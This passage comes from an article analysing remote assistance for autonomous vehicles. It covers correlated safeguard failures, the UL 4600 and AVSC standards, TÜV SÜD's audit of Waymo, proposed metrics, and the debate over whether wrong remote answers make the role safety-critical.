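Suppose the company replaced the emergency braking with a radar-based system, which low sun does not affect, and that this system missed 5 per cent of hazards in every condition. It would miss no fewer hazards on average than the old system, but all three layers would fail together in only 1 in 3,300 requests. A safeguard that fails at different times from the others can therefore improve safety more than one with a lower average failure rate.

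Several things besides the cameras could both make a vehicle need remote assistance and make that assistance fail. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* maps the functions of an automated vehicle and finds that the ADS and the remote operation system share some of them. A fault in a shared function could make the vehicle uncertain and also cut it off from help. A power cut can turn off traffic lights, which leads vehicles to request help, and also disable the mobile network that carries the requests. The agent may look at a three-dimensional picture drawn by the same software that missed the object.

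Training can also link the agents' errors to the vehicle's. Motional says in its letter that the path plans its agents have reviewed can become "high-confidence training data" for the whole fleet. This is a sensible way to reduce requests, but if agents regularly misread a certain kind of barrier, the software may learn their mistake, and the vehicle will then make it without asking. Any later agreement between agent and vehicle about that kind of barrier would not be evidence that they had read it correctly.

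To detect shared causes, a company has to test the safeguards on the same scenes and count how often they fail together. It can choose difficult conditions, dirty a lens, cut the connection during a session, or close a centre during a surge drill. Random driving is a poor substitute because it includes little of the low sun that causes most of the failures in the example.

### What the standards ask for

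UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, including road vehicles. Its publisher, the American standards organisation UL, says it lists the topics a safety case must address, in the form of claims. It allows for the fact that there may be no human operator to deal with faults, and covers products that perform safely "without human intervention". A company that relies on people must therefore add them to the safety case on its own initiative. According to The Robot Report, the standard covers metrics and safety performance indicators but sets no performance criteria or pass mark, and contains no guidance on human supervision. A company could accept late answers in 5 per cent of cases, or in 0.5 per cent, as long as it justified the figure.

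UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* notes that this person may work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that each claim leads to its evidence, which makes the standard a good way to find missing arguments. However, the company doesn't have to publish the case, and the assessment report states how far the case conforms to the standard without revealing its contents, so outsiders can't use the report to learn how often agents are wrong.

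The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, wrote the main guideline on remote assistance. The guideline (AVSC, 2023) covers the events that may trigger a request, the data the vehicle may send, the agent's response and possible training. It also distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Interiano writes that Aurora led the work on these definitions.

AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes an example from the guideline in which construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder. The ADS doesn't normally drive on the shoulder, so it asks an agent to confirm that it may follow the markings. The guideline treats remote assistance as not safety-critical, meaning agents are not expected to notice a danger and intervene. But an agent who wrongly confirmed the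 markings could send the vehicle onto a shoulder where people are working.

AVSC (2026) added a guideline on agents' training, qualification, assessment and human factors on 25 August 2026. The guideline is relevant to whether agents answer correctly, but the only published audit of a remote assistance programme was done too early to use it.

### What TÜV SÜD audited at Waymo

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited both its safety case programme and its remote assistance. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed how Waymo creates claims, identifies evidence and manages the process, and interviewed staff. They confirmed that the programme follows ISO 15026-2 and AVSC's guideline on assessing safety cases. For remote assistance, they examined training and daily practice, spent several days at a site and confirmed that Waymo follows the 2023 AVSC guideline. In its letter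 to the senator, Waymo adds that they also looked at cybersecurity and at whether the agents' tasks count as assistance rather than remote driving.

The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has procedures and follows them. TÜV SÜD's Bijoy Bhaskaran describes the aim as "procedural rigor and implementation evidence". Auditors can confirm that a company has a sound method for supporting its claims without testing whether each claim is true. Waymo's accounts mention no measurement of late answers, wrong answers or the share of wrong answers that its vehicles accept.

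An agent gave the wrong answer in Austin about two months after the announcement. The error shows how little a regulator could conclude from the audit about the risk of a particular type of answer. It doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake, since good procedures can't prevent every error.

Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures that would help fill the gap:

- response time for stopped vehicles
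- vehicles that staff have to recover
- disruptions to emergency responders
- collisions involving remote assistance
- forced minimal risk manoeuvres
- time needed to put an avoidance area into effect
- violations of avoidance areas
- repeated incidents
- downtime of the remote centre
- downtime of the fleet

They would show a good deal about waiting, response times and outages. A company would still need to count unflagged errors and wrong answers that don't end in a collision, such as the one in Austin.

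### Whether remote assistance is safety-critical

The companies argue that the ADS is safe without remote assistance. Aurora requires that a missing reply not affect the truck's safety, Zoox says that its agents need not respond in real time to avoid a collision, and Motional says that it doesn't use remote assistance as a "failsafe". Tesla is less consistent, saying that its ADS can drive safely without remote assistance but also that the people in these roles "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". Waymo describes asking for help even when the ADS could proceed as "a helpful safety redundancy". A company that credits its agents with making driving safer can't reasonably leave the harm that their mistakes may do out of its safety case.

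Koopman's view seems to have become stricter. Commenting on the 2023 AVSC guideline, he told AutoVision News that frequent requests for help might be a concern for a company's costs but not for safety, though he warned about a vehicle that fails to request help when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it". His *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* argues instead that the test should be whether an agent's decision can hurt someone, rather than whether the agent has a steering wheel. His example is a Waymo car that drove through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported.

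Senator Markey and Missy Cummings, who both want federal requirements for remote operations, also treat remote staff as part of the system's safety.

Official definitions don't settle the matter. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes "immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance, but lists safety among the things remote assistance supports. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal on United Nations vehicle rules, refers to cases where the ADS "requires support for tactical functions" while still performing the whole dynamic driving task, and notes that this is a developing area.

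Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "safety-critical". When the companies say remote assistance is not safety-critical, they mostly mean that nobody gets hurt if an answer fails to arrive. Koopman says it is, meaning that somebody may get hurt if the answer is wrong. Both claims can be true of the same request, so it helps to test both for each type.

| Request | If nobody answers | If the answer is wrong | What the onboard check can catch |
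|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cabin dirty? | The next trip starts late | The next passenger gets a dirty car | Nothing, but little is at stake |
| Which lane do the cones close? | The car waits | It enters a lane where people may be working | Workers and equipment that it detects |
| Is the traffic light red? | The car waits at the line | It drives into crossing traffic | Crossing vehicles that it detects in time |
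| Is this object an empty bag? | The car stays stopped | It drives into something solid, or someone | Little, if the answer overrides the sensors |
| May the car cross the solid line to pass a van? | The car stays behind the van | It meets oncoming traffic | Oncoming vehicles in view |
| Is it safe to move after a crash? | The car stays where it is | It injures someone underneath | Little, because its sensors see poorly there |
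| How can the car get off a rail crossing? | A train may hit it | It stays on the rails or hits something | Obstacles on the way out |

If the car has stopped somewhere safe, the companies are right that a missing answer is not dangerous, except for the request in the last row. If the car is in a motorway lane or blocking an ambulance, a missing answer is dangerous for the other requests too. Koopman's claim about wrong answers holds for every request except the one in the first row.

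The companies reply to Koopman that the ADS would reject dangerous advice, but the onboard check is weak when the question is what colour a light is, what an object is, or whether a person is under the car. In the red-light case and the Austin case, vehicles acted on wrong answers to such questions, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

Rudin and colleagues recommend that companies develop, test and operate remote assistance as safety-critical until they have enough evidence that it doesn't introduce safety risks. This is the right default, because the companies hold nearly all of the data. It also needn't mean extra precautions for every request. A company could quickly show that cabin checks are harmless and leave them to agents with little training, but require a second agent, a video replay or a longer wait for questions about traffic lights and crashes.

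Koopman expects that if nobody treats the remote agent's role as safety-critical, competition will push companies towards cheap, poorly trained staff and eventually chatbots. He would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its system accepts bad advice, and strongly opposes a rule that blames the agent. His approach gives the manufacturer a reason to improve the onboard check of advice, whereas a company that could blame an agent might dismiss that person and leave the check unchanged.

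A chatbot could answer a thousand vehicles at once, so it would remove the queue. But it would receive the same camera images as the vehicle and might have been trained on similar data. Before replacing its human agents, a company would have to measure the chatbot's error rate for each type of request and how often it is wrong in the same scenes as the ADS.
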